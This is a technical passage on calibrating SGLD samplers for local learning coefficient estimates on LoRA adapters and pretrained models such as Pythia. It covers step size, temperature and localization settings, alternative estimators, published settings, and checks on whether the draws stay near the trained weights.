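An SGLD run on adapter weights has seven main settings. The inverse temperature τ and the localization strength γ define the localized posterior, so changing either one changes the number that a perfect sampler would return. The step size η (many papers write ε), burn-in, chain length, number of chains and batch size affect only how closely the draws follow that distribution. Only some bad choices are visible in the loss trace, a plot of the recorded loss at each step.

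| Setting | If too small | If too large | Sign in the loss trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | Estimate too low, because the draws stay near w* | Estimate too high, then divergence | Slow rise if too small, spikes if far too large, nothing if moderately too large |
| Inverse temperature τ | Draws reach other solutions, and flat directions stop counting | Sampling needs smaller steps and longer chains | Jump to a new level if too small, slow rise if too large |
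| Localization γ | Draws leave the neighbourhood of w* | Estimate too low | Long climb if too small, a steady trace just above L(w*) if too large |
| Burn-in | Estimate too low | Fewer draws, so more random error | Recorded part still rising if too short |
| Chain length | Estimate too low | Wasted compute | Often nothing |
| Number of chains | More random error | Wasted compute | Chains average different levels |
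| Batch size | Estimate too high | Wasted compute | Steady but raised level |

### Step size

Take one direction of a quadratic loss, with curvature μ and displacement x from w*. The loss and the Gaussian pull together push x back with strength k = τμ + γ, so one SGLD step is

x_{t+1} = (1 − ηk/2) x_t + √η ξ_t

Each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − ηk/2)² and adds η. The variance V stops changing when V = (1 − ηk/2)² V + η, which gives

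V = (1/k) · 1/(1 − ηk/4)

Along a direction whose correct variance is 1/k, a finite step size η multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − ηk/4). The excess is 5 percent at ηk = 0.2 and 33 percent at ηk = 1. It grows without limit as ηk approaches 4, and beyond that the chain diverges. The direction's contribution to the LLC estimate is proportional to its variance, so it has the same percentage error.

At ηk = 1 the trace still levels off, so a stable trace doesn't show that the step is small enough. Spikes appear when the step is close to the stability limit, or when the chain enters a region where the loss curves more steeply than it does at w*. An estimate above half the parameter count, which is r(m + d)/2 for an adapter, is certainly wrong. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, RMSProp-SGLD returned values orders of magnitude above this bound.

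### Burn-in, chain length and number of chains

Smaller steps reduce the inflation but slow the chain down. After t steps, a chain that starts at w* has reached a fraction 1 − (1 − ηk/2)^{2t} of its final variance, or about 1 − e^{−ηkt}. If η = 0.2/k_max, where k_max is the value of k in the steepest direction, that direction reaches 95 percent of its final variance in about 15 steps. A direction with k 1,000 times smaller reaches 18 percent after 1,000 steps and 86 percent after 10,000.

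To see the effect on an estimate, consider an invented adapter with 3,000 steep directions and 3,000 directions that are 1,000 times flatter. If γ is negligible, the right answer is 3,000. The expected estimate from the loss at the end of the chain is:

| η · k_max | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,499 | 2,092 |
| 0.05 | 1,592 | 3,009 |
| 0.2 | 1,851 | 3,079 |
| 1 | 2,948 | 3,500 |

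The best value in the short-chain column, 2,948, comes from two errors that nearly cancel. The steep directions contribute a third too much and the flat directions a third too little.

It is hard to tell from the trace that a chain is too short. At η · k_max = 0.2, the expected estimate rises by only 25 between steps 900 and 1,000, while individual draws fluctuate by about 40 even without minibatch noise. Discarding the steep initial rise as burn-in therefore doesn't ensure that the flat directions have equilibrated.

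A short chain also sets a curvature threshold. If the pull is weak, a direction counts substantially only if ητμT is at least about 1, where T is the number of steps. When γ is well below 1/(ηT), the chain length determines which directions count, and γ has almost no effect. In the settings Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, 1/(ηT) is 1,000 and γ is 1, so the chain length set the threshold.

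Successive draws are correlated, so a chain contains far less information than the same number of independent draws. At ηk = 0.2, it takes about 10 steps to get one independent value of x², and about 10,000 in a direction 1,000 times flatter. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend judging a run by its effective sample size, the equivalent number of independent draws.

Random error is usually a smaller problem than bias. Under the volume law, τ times the loss gap has variance λ, so averaging N independent draws gives a standard error of √(λ/N). With λ = 5,000 and 100 independent draws, the standard error is about 7, not counting minibatch noise in the recorded losses.

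Running several chains measures the random error but not a bias they share. Chains that all start at w* can give similar estimates that are far too low. A stronger test starts some chains from displaced weights with a higher loss, such as the endpoint of a run at lower τ with larger steps. If the two groups approach the same level from above and below, the chains are probably long enough.

Long chains are slow to run on large models. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU for one estimate on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with four chains of 100 steps. At the same time per step, four chains of 10,000 steps would take about 350 hours. Sampling only an adapter saves memory, but each step still requires passes through the whole network.

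### Batch size

Minibatch gradients add noise beyond what SGLD adds deliberately. If the minibatch gradient in some direction has variance v, each step adds η²τ²v/4 to the variance of x, on top of the intended η. This multiplies the final variance by a further factor of 1 + ητ²v/4.

For cross-entropy, we can estimate v from the curvature. If the model's predictions match the data distribution, the gradient on a single example has variance μ in a direction of curvature μ, so a minibatch of b examples has v = μ/b. At ητμ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 0.05 τ/b. The variance is therefore about 5 percent too large with τ = 30 and b = 32, but about eight times too large with τ = 72,000 and b = 500. Reducing the excess in the second case to 5 percent would take a step size 144 times smaller, and the chain would have to be 144 times as long to explore the same region.

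Minibatch gradient noise can cause an error that resembles that of a moderately large step, with a trace that is steady but too high. Doubling the batch size at fixed η tests for this directly, because the estimate should fall if gradient noise was inflating it. The KL loss avoids most of the problem, since every minibatch has zero gradient at w*.

### Inverse temperature and localization

Gradient noise helps explain why few experimenters use the theoretical value β = 1/log n. Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that other inverse temperatures are more convenient because SGLD behaves better. Urdshals and colleagues used τ = 30 for every Pythia model because the theoretical value of τ, about 72,000 for a million examples, didn't give stable estimates.

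In practice, multiplying by τ doesn't compensate for the change in temperature as it would in principle, because the curvature threshold γ/τ also changes. With τ = 30 and γ = 300, as in the Pythia experiments, the threshold is 10, and a direction with curvature 1 contributes 1/22 instead of 1/2. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and describe such values as unrealistic. The high threshold and the short chains would both push the estimates down. Urdshals and colleagues also cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that temperature controls the resolution of the sampler, so that at low τ it doesn't detect the finer structure of the loss.

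If τ is far too low, the draws can cross into the neighbourhood of another solution, and the estimate no longer describes w*. A higher τ prevents this and also reduces a small bias that occurs when the multiplicity exceeds 1. Cullen and colleagues give the size of this bias as (multiplicity − 1)/log τ. For the two-weight loss u²v², which has multiplicity 2, the bias lowers the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.39 at τ = 10,000. The bias is negligible for an adapter whose λ is in the thousands.

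γ determines how far the draws can spread along flat directions. Given enough steps, a weight that doesn't affect the loss reaches a standard deviation of 1/√γ. If a typical adapter entry is 0.02, γ = 1 allows a standard deviation 50 times that size. Reducing it to a tenth of the typical entry requires γ = 250,000, which makes the curvature threshold 3.5 even with τ = 72,000. Unless τ is large enough, no value of γ can both keep the draws close to w* and include very flat directions in the count.

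Cullen and colleagues advise raising τ before adding any pull, since the pull changes the distribution. For an adapter, raising τ can't replace the pull, because gauge changes leave the loss unchanged at any temperature. When Cullen and colleagues trained one network and varied only the sampler's settings, the estimates differed by orders of magnitude and depended log-linearly on γ, the strength of the pull, at each of several step sizes. An excessive γ is particularly misleading because the trace settles quickly and never spikes. If doubling γ halves the estimate, the pull dominates and the result measures total curvature.

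The threshold can also explain low estimates in models that aren't singular. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 1,000 on three intervals. The estimates were below half the parameter count, and furthest below it on the narrowest interval. This is probably because high powers barely affect the loss there. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the mean square of x²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the loss has almost no curvature with respect to its coefficient. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can agree on a restricted interval, which is impossible if they must agree on the whole interval.

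### Estimators that use the temperature

The standard estimator compares the average loss E(τ) with the loss at w*. Other estimators use the way the average changes with temperature. They all start from the approximation

E(τ) ≈ L(w*) + λ/τ

which is a straight line of slope λ when plotted against 1/τ. An exact identity says that the slope at any point equals τ² times the variance of the loss over the draws. Physicists call the corresponding quantity a heat capacity.

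The table shows the results of five estimators, with perfect sampling, on the loss from the first section with curvatures 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, at τ/γ = 10⁴. The true LLC is 2.

| Estimator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-temperature | τ (E(τ) − L(w*)) | 1.250 |
| Heat-capacity | τ² × variance of the loss | 1.115 |
| Two-temperature | (E(τ₁) − E(τ₂)) / (1/τ₁ − 1/τ₂), with τ₁ = τ and τ₂ = 4τ | 1.194 |
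| Linear multi-temperature | Slope of a straight line fitted to E against 1/τ | 1.077 |
| Curvature-corrected multi-temperature | Slope at τ of a quadratic fitted to E against 1/τ | 1.128 |

The last two rows use six temperatures between τ/4 and 4τ, spaced as in the experiments of Ferry and colleagues, who introduced the curvature-corrected version because a straight-line fit depends on which temperatures one includes. The quadratic term accounts for the curvature, which brings the result closer to the heat-capacity value at τ.

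The estimators disagree here because one direction is exactly at the threshold. If a direction's variance is c/(τμ), it adds c/2 to the single-temperature estimate and c²/2 to the heat-capacity estimate. With perfect sampling c is τμ/(τμ + γ), which is below 1, so the heat-capacity estimate is lower. An unfinished chain also makes c smaller. Too large a step can push c above 1 and make the heat-capacity estimate the higher of the two. (Minibatch noise in the recorded losses also raises it unless one corrects for the noise.)

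Disagreement between estimators can also reveal that w* isn't a minimum. For the linear loss that gave a single-temperature estimate of −100 in the first section, Cai shows that the heat-capacity estimate is +100. The two-temperature estimate from τ and 4τ is +400. None of the three is a valid LLC. If the chain settles around a nearby minimum with a lower loss, only the single-temperature estimate is affected, because the other four estimators don't use L(w*).

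Ferry and colleagues include the disagreement between estimates in their error bars. For the straight-line estimate, they add half its difference from the curvature-corrected estimate to the random error. For the curvature-corrected estimate, they use half the change that results from narrowing the range of temperatures. In the example above, half the difference between the two estimates is 0.025, although both are about 0.9 below the true LLC. The error bar accounts for curvature within the chosen range but not for flat directions that the sampler would detect only at much larger τ.

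Cullen and colleagues suggest plotting single-temperature estimates against 1/log τ and extrapolating to zero as another correction. This removes the bias from multiplicity but can give a wrong value when curvatures span a broad range. With γ = 1, the same four-direction loss gives 1.250 at τ = 10⁴ and 1.745 at τ = 10⁶, which extrapolate to 2.7.

Random error is a strong reason not to use the heat-capacity estimator for adapters. Its standard error is about λ√(2/N), which is 707 for λ = 5,000 and 100 independent draws, compared with 7 for the single-temperature estimator. The heat-capacity estimator would need 10,000 times as many draws to match that precision. The two-temperature estimator has a standard error of about 10 with 100 draws at each of τ and 4τ, so reporting it alongside the single-temperature estimate is a practical check at this scale.

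### A calibration routine

One can calibrate an adapter sampler as follows:

1. Fix the loss and the treatment of the factors A and B. Choose γ from the largest acceptable movement of the weights, and τ from the smallest curvature that should count.
2. For plain SGLD, estimate the largest curvature with repeated Hessian-vector products, and start from η = 0.2/k_max. An adaptive sampler rescales its steps, so begin with a wide sweep instead.
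3. Sweep η over at least two orders of magnitude, on an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, and look for a plateau.
4. Sweep γ by a factor of ten in each direction at the chosen η.
5. Repeat the chosen run with chains ten times as long, then with twice the batch size. Compare separate chains, including some from displaced starting points.
6. Run the same settings on a synthetic low-rank problem of the same shape, with known λ.

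In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a version of the third step. They swept η and τ over a grid on a few training runs and checkpoints, and chose values in a range where the estimate didn't depend on η.

A plateau in η shows that the inflation from large steps and the shortfall from small ones are both small for the directions that have already settled, but other relevant directions may not have settled yet. In the invented adapter with two groups of directions, raising η tenfold from 0.005/k_max changes the 1,000-step estimate by only 6 percent, yet both estimates are about half the correct value, and only the longer chain reveals this error.

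A plateau in γ is potentially stronger evidence, because it suggests that few directions have curvatures in the range that γ/τ covers, though flatter directions may exist below that range. The plateau can also be false, because γ has little effect on a chain that is too short. With the η and T that Lau and colleagues used, raising γ from 1 to 10 would barely change the estimate, whatever the curvatures were. In a model like Pythia-1B, whose curvature spectrum has no gap, there may be no true plateau. In that case, it's better to report the estimate as a function of γ/τ than to select one value.

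The synthetic test in the last step replaces the network's loss with ½‖BA − B\*A\*‖², where A\* and B\* are the trained factors, scaled by a constant so that its largest curvature matches that of the real loss. The gradients with respect to A and B are then simple matrix products, so running long chains takes little compute. Adding artificial gradient noise makes the test more realistic.

The result can be compared with the true λ, which is 6,112 for a 768-by-768 layer with r = ρ = 8, and with the soft rank at the chosen settings. The soft rank is 3,061 if the factors are balanced, all eight singular values of the update are 0.01, the constant is 1 and γ/τ = 0.01. A sampler that returns about 3,061 is then working correctly, and the gap between its result and the true λ comes from the choice of γ/τ. If it returns 2,500, the error probably comes from the step size, chain length or gradient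 noise.

Lakkapragada ran a comparable test on two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and outputs, varying the rank r from 1 to 100. The theoretical value of λ is 100r − 0.5r². A quadratic fitted to the estimates had coefficients of 87.3 and −0.43, so the estimates followed the shape of the theoretical curve but were roughly 13 percent too low. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) chose a range of settings for which estimates on deep linear networks matched the true λ.

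Passing such a test shows that the sampler can handle the product BA, but not the rest of the network. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in deep linear networks, λ always equals half the number of independent constraints that define the solution set. In other networks λ can be lower, for example where the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance from the solution set.

### Published settings

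The table shows settings published in 2025 and 2026. A blank cell means the source's summary of settings doesn't include the value.

| Source and model | Step size | τ | γ | γ/τ | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, small regression transformers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 8 of 4,000 steps, with a burn-in of 2,500 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia-14M | 10⁻³ | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 of 200 steps |
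| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 10 | 4 of 100 steps |
| *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, deep linear network | 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | |
| Lakkapragada, modular arithmetic | 3 × 10⁻³ | | 5 | | 500 steps |
| Lakkapragada, low-rank linear networks | 10⁻³ | | 1 | | 2,000 steps |
| Ferry and colleagues, adapters for rotated digits | | 8 to 805 | 1 | 0.001 to 0.12 | 4 sets of 12 |
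| Cullen and colleagues, typical ranges | | | | | 4 or 8 of 200 to 1,000 draws, after a burn-in of 100 to 500 |

The values of γ/τ differ by a factor of 30,000, but part of that spread has no practical effect. For the regression transformers, 1/(ηT) is 5, far above γ = 0.01, so the chain length rather than γ determined the curvature threshold, which was about 0.17 instead of 0.0003.

Copying a row also requires care with units. The Pythia step sizes are for an adaptive sampler, so they aren't comparable with those for plain SGLD. *Influence Dynamics* lists its inverse temperature as β, which is assumed to be τ in the table. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives localization as a variance, equal to 1/γ, and Cai gives it as a radius h, where γ = 1/h².

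*Influence Dynamics* used the settings in its row to estimate influence, not the LLC. Of the settings it swept, these gave the highest correlation between influence estimates and the effects of actually leaving out training examples. The correlation changed smoothly across the sweep, which suggests that slightly different settings would have worked nearly as well for that task.

### Whether rankings survive a change of settings

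Many applications need only the order of the estimates, but that order can depend on the settings. Suppose model A has 10 directions of curvature 1, and model B has 30 directions of curvature 10⁻⁴. At τ/γ = 100, the soft ranks are 4.95 for A and 0.15 for B. At τ/γ = 10⁶, they are 5.0 and 14.9. The true values are 5 and 15, so the first setting gives the wrong order even with perfect sampling.

The ranking test by Hitchcock and Hoogland, in which the adaptive samplers did best, varied the step size but not γ/τ. It was probably easier than comparing checkpoints of one adapter, because the networks within a size class differed in depth, and in width by a factor of four to ten.

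Cai computed a noise-corrected heat-capacity estimate at four localization radii for each of five training runs of a small image classifier. The estimate fell early in training and rose later in 19 of the 20 combinations, so the shape of the curve was robust to the choice of radius in that model.

Urdshals and colleagues kept τ and γ fixed and mainly compared checkpoints of the same model. They assumed, but didn't test, that temperature doesn't distort these comparisons. Their step sizes and chain lengths differed between model sizes, so comparisons across sizes are less reliable. No published study appears to have tested whether LoRA checkpoints keep the same ranking when γ/τ changes.

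## Testing whether the estimate is meaningful around a large pretrained model

The calibration routine in the previous section tests whether a chain samples the distribution that τ and γ define. A chain can pass this test and still produce an estimate that has little to do with the trained model, because the distribution may be concentrated away from the trained weights. This is a serious concern for large pretrained models, and the evidence on it is mixed.

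### The objection

The theory assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss. Pretraining usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and a pretrained model is even less likely to be at a minimum of the loss on one particular task.

The theory also describes the limit in which the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, but a sampler works at a finite tolerance, whose size can be calculated from the estimate. Since λ̂ is τ times the average rise in loss, the average rise is λ̂/τ. Urdshals and colleagues obtained estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia models with τ = 30. An estimate of 200 would mean that the loss rose by an average of 6.7 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). If the trained model had a loss of 2.5 nats, the draws had an average loss of 9.2, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

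A network with a loss of 9.2 no longer behaves like the trained model. An estimate based on such draws measures how badly noise damages the network, which may have little to do with the volume of good solutions near w*. The usual diagnostics may not reveal the problem, because several chains can agree closely when noise has damaged the network to a similar degree in all of them.

### Where standard chains go in Pythia-1B

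Ji and colleagues tested this objection in Pythia-1B, which has 154 public pretraining checkpoints. The model had to predict the next closing bracket in strings with four types of nested brackets. A simple algorithm solves this task, so they knew what a correct computation has to track. The final checkpoint ranks the correct bracket first at 59.5 percent of scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are often legal continuations too.

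The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feedforward block, for a total of 144 components. The SGLD test covered five of these components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each of the 24 combinations. Each chain ran for 160 steps with γ = 100, the default localization in a standard software library. The table gives medians over the chains, except in the last column, which is for the full model at the final checkpoint. Displacement is relative to the root-mean-square size of the weights.

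| Settings | Displacement | KL from the checkpoint | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| γ = 100, τ = 636, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, τ = 636, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| γ = 100, τ = 1,700, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| γ = 0.012 to 0.1, τ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| γ = 10⁶, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

With γ = 100, every chain moved the weights by several times their typical size and substantially changed the model's predictions. Longer chains would probably have moved the weights further, because this value of γ lets an unconstrained weight vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is several times the typical weight's size.

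In two of these runs, the loss of the full model fell below its original value because the sampler was fine-tuning the model on the bracket strings. At the smaller step size, the LLC estimate was negative for at least 21 of the 24 combinations, with a median of −172 at τ = 636 and −544 at τ = 1,700. A low loss is therefore not evidence that the draws still resemble the checkpoint.

The row with τ = 1.77 shows the settings from an earlier sweep by Ji and colleagues over all the components and checkpoints. When they repeated some of those runs with the same random noise but without the loss gradient, the full model's average loss was 11.59 instead of 10.56. The noise therefore caused the rise in loss, and the gradient reduced it by only about a tenth.

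Stronger localization keeps the draws close, but at these temperatures it removes almost all influence of the loss. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping the displacement at 0.05 requires γ ≈ 700,000. If r is the standard deviation that the pull allows, and both r and the curvatures are measured in units of typical weight size, the curvature threshold γ/τ becomes 1/(τr²), which is about 0.6 for r = 0.05 and τ = 636. In one attention head of the final model, the curvatures of all 2.1 million directions add up to only about 0.1, so no direction reaches the threshold. The estimate is about 0.08, and draws from the localizing Gaussian alone, ignoring the loss, would give almost the same value.

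Raising τ together with γ should solve this in principle. Ji and colleagues tried it on seven components, with τ up to a million. Their sampler computed gradients on the full dataset and accepted or rejected each step. Most of the chains that failed the convergence tests had τ of 100,000 or more. At those values, the steepest directions forced the sampler to take small steps, and the other directions settled too slowly. The localized chains that did converge had τ of 10,000 or less, where the loss still had little effect on the draws.

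### Measuring where predictions are preserved

Since no setting of the chain gave what they wanted, Ji and colleagues fixed the region in advance. A draw is inside it if all of the following hold:

- The KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The cross-entropy changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.
- No weight matrix or bias vector moves by more than half its typical size.

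The limits on predictions apply both to the bracket positions and to all positions in the text. Predictions must also stay within these limits at half and a quarter of the displacement, which helps exclude draws that lie beyond a region where predictions are bad.

They drew 128 random Gaussian directions for each component instead of running a chain, and evaluated each direction with both signs at several radii r. Across 33 components and all 154 checkpoints, every draw stayed inside the region for 98 percent of the component–checkpoint pairs at r = 0.05, 52 percent at r = 0.2 and 18 percent at r = 0.4. They then weighted each draw by exp(−τK), where K is its KL loss, so that the weighted draws represent the localized posterior. This method, called importance weighting, fails at high τ because a few draws receive nearly all the weight.

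They also computed the loss that curvature alone predicts for the same draws, ½uᵀFu, where u is the displacement and F is the curvature matrix of the KL loss at the checkpoint. F is also the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the predictions. Because both calculations use the same draws, most of the sampling error cancels, and even a small difference is visible. The median discrepancy between the measured and predicted losses was 0.16 percent at r = 0.05, 0.65 percent at r = 0.1 and 9.8 percent at r = 0.4.

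The discrepancy has a simple form. Because the draws come in pairs with opposite signs, the odd powers of r cancel, and the average loss is

K̄(r) = A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms

where A is half the sum of the curvatures and B is the quartic coefficient. At half the radius, the two terms are Ar²/4 and Br⁴/16. Subtracting four times that average from K̄(r) eliminates A and leaves ¾Br⁴, from which one can compute B directly. For one feedforward block in the final model, A = 0.506 and B = 1.215. The quartic term adds 2.4 percent to the quadratic one at r = 0.1 and 9.6 percent at r = 0.2. Estimates of B from different radii agreed closely, so it is a property of the checkpoint and doesn't depend on the choice of radius.

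For temperatures that importance weighting couldn't reach, Ji and colleagues estimated the spectrum of F and computed the soft rank from it. A head with A = 0.05 and a typical spectrum would have a soft rank of 0.5 at τr² = 10, about 140 at 10⁴ and about 2,150 at 10⁶, compared with about a million for half its parameter count. To check the soft rank's accuracy, they drew samples from the Gaussian posterior that F predicts and measured the quartic correction, which was typically 0.03 percent at τr² = 10⁴.

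The local estimate for Pythia-1B is meaningful, but at the resolutions measured it adds almost no information beyond the curvature spectrum. Directions in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance could still affect the true LLC, but they would matter only at finer resolutions.

### Local geometry and the bracket circuit

Ji and colleagues also asked whether the geometry reflects what each component does. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit of 26 components that completes brackets in five stages. The components encode each token, update a record of the open brackets, read off the required type, select the matching closing bracket and shape the final prediction. When they removed the 24-dimensional subspace in which the network stores the record, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6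 percent.

They measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and computing the KL divergence from the original predictions. For each of the 144 components, they computed a partial rank correlation between the changes in this effect and the changes in A from one checkpoint to the next. They adjusted for changes in the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97 percent of the components had a positive correlation.

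Most of this association comes from a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was 0.50. When they used the effect of one randomly chosen other component instead, it was 0.26. Some of the association is specific to individual components, since the correlation with a component's own effect was higher than its typical correlation with other components' effects in 82 percent of cases. But changes in A would be a poor way to identify which component is changing its role.

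A also sums curvatures, while the LLC counts directions. The soft rank at τr² = 10⁶ is closer to a count, and it was more specific to individual components, with a correlation of 0.40 with a component's own effect and 0.13 with the median effect. Among the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more influential along directions that the data already constrained, which raises the curvature but not the count.

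The exact LLC can behave the same way. If a model's output is sθ and the loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², then λ is 1/2 for every positive s. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by ½s², which can be arbitrarily small or large. The correlation between LLC estimates and causal importance, whether low or high, therefore isn't enough to show whether the estimates are right.

The results also depend on the data. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between the 144 components' sampled LLC estimates and their causal effects was 0.64 on the bracket strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although the natural-text test had only 177 scored positions.

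When SGLD chains leave the region, as they did in the earlier sweep, a curve of the estimate over training can mostly reflect changes in the model's own loss. For the full model in that sweep, assuming that the draws had an average loss of about 9.8 nats at every checkpoint accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the estimate. Under that assumption, the estimate is proportional to a constant minus the model's loss, so it rises as the model improves. The correlation between the estimate and the negative of the model's loss was 0.99 over all 154 checkpoints. The constant fitted much less well after step 2,000, so it doesn't fully explain the later changes in the estimate.

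For single components, the estimates from the same sweep tracked how accurately a linear probe could decode the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a median partial correlation of 0.46, while no local quantity did. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02. Sampling far from w* can evidently measure something related to learning, but there is no reason to interpret the result as a volume exponent at w*.

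### Compressibility of the Pythia models

The strongest evidence for whole-model estimates comes from the compression experiments of Urdshals and colleagues. They rounded every weight of a Pythia model to evenly spaced levels and found the fewest levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. They tested models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. Straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98, although they left out some checkpoints. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave a similar but less consistent trend, which levelled off late in training for the largest model.

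They explain the link by comparing volumes. If the rounding grid has spacing h in each of D dimensions, each cell has a volume proportional to hᴰ. The cell around w* must fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. This gives a requirement of about

(λ/D) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight

At ε = 0.5, the requirement is λ/D bits per weight, which can't exceed half a bit because λ is at most D/2. Rounding to three values takes 1.6 bits per weight, so the constants the argument omits must dominate at this tolerance. The theory predicts that a higher LLC makes a model harder to compress, but the experiment can't confirm the size of any estimate.

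Training time is a bigger problem for the interpretation. In most of the models, the estimated LLC and the number of levels both rose steadily during training, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. Rounding and sampling also both disturb the weights and record the loss, so the two measurements could agree even if neither measured a volume exponent.

One of the additional experiments counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If the sampler only added equal noise to every weight, its estimates should follow how much equal noise the model tolerates. Urdshals and colleagues measured that tolerance and found no simple relationship with the LLC. They found a clearer relationship when the noise was proportional to the size of each weight. However, their sampler adapts its step size to each weight, so the noise it added wasn't equal across weights.

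The compression results are good evidence that the estimates track some real change in the models during pretraining. A stronger test would be to check whether changes in the LLC between neighbouring checkpoints predict changes in compressibility after adjusting for loss and training step, as Ji and colleagues did for causal effects. Comparing models that have equal loss but were trained differently would also help.

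### Reweighting the training data of a reward model

Wang and colleagues used their samples for a more demanding task, predicting the result of an intervention. In this study, mentioned earlier, they used covariances between losses to reweight the training data of a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model had learned to favour long and heavily formatted responses. Its training set contained 74,508 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. For each pair, they computed a susceptibility from the samples, which is a covariance-based prediction of how a benchmark loss would change if the pair had more weight in training.

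They used three benchmark losses, one for each difficulty level of RM-Bench. Length and formatting favour the right answer on its Easy questions and the wrong one on its Hard questions. They solved for the smallest change in the training weights predicted to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, then retrained the reward model. Accuracy on the Hard questions rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent, a gain of 14.2 points with a standard error of 1.2 over five runs.

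Length alone doesn't account for this result. Reweighting the pairs by difference in length raised Hard accuracy to 72.0 percent but lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3 percent. It also lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for the sampled weights in a matching run. The length-based version wasn't tuned, so a better one may exist. Both benchmarks were also used to choose the intervention, so neither was a fully independent test.

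The sampling took about 2,000 GPU-hours and appears to have moved all the reward model's weights. Wang and colleagues define w as the model's weights and mention no restriction to an adapter or particular layers. The study is therefore probably evidence about sampling a whole network, and its success needn't carry over to an adapter. Its localization was also much stronger than in the standard runs on Pythia-1B. With γ = 50,000, an unconstrained weight has a standard deviation of 0.0045 instead of 0.1, so the draws probably stayed much closer to the trained model. Wang and colleagues don't report how far the draws moved or how much the predictions changed.

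Wang and colleagues never computed λ, so their result doesn't validate it. A covariance doesn't depend on L(w*), so it avoids the error that occurs when the loss at w* is above the nearby minimum. Their method is also less sensitive to errors of scale. If the draws had three times the correct variance in every direction, the covariances and the LLC estimate would both be about three times too large. Wang and colleagues tuned the overall strength of the reweighting, which would compensate for the factor of three in the covariances, but nothing would correct the LLC estimate.

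The loss may have barely influenced the draws. At τ = 300, the curvature threshold γ/τ was 167. If most of the relevant curvatures were below that, the weights varied almost independently with variance 1/γ, and the covariance of two losses was approximately gᵢᵀgⱼ/γ, where gᵢ and gⱼ are their gradients. Comparing gradients can identify useful training examples without any information about volume. A reweighting based directly on gradient similarity would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

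Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for other models. The gain on Hard questions was 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter version, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weights reflect something about the data itself. If so, the method is more useful in practice, but its success is weaker evidence about the geometry around one checkpoint.

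### Checks for an adapter

Four checks can show where an adapter sampler's draws lie. They need only a few dozen saved draws of A and B. In the earlier 7-billion-parameter example, each draw has 16.8 million adapter weights and takes up 67 megabytes.

One check is to compute the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to each saved draw's predictions, on both the fine-tuning data and ordinary text. Ordinary text is included because a draw can preserve the answers to the fine-tuning questions while damaging the rest of the model's behaviour. If the sampler already uses the KL loss, the average KL on the sampling data is λ̂/τ. An adapter with an LLC of 5,000 therefore needs τ = 250,000 to keep the average at the 0.02 nats that Ji and colleagues allowed. At τ = 30, an estimate of 5,000 would require an average of 167 nats, so the sampler would almost certainly return a much smaller number.

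The right limit won't always be 0.02 nats. For an adapter, a natural comparison is the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs. If fine-tuning changed the predictions by 0.1 nats, draws that change them by 0.5 nats vary too much to describe what fine-tuning did.

To measure relative weight displacement, it's better to compare the change in the update, BA − B\*A\*, with both the learned update and the pretrained matrix than to look at A and B separately. The separate changes are hard to interpret because of the gauge symmetry, and the relative change in B is undefined when B is zero.

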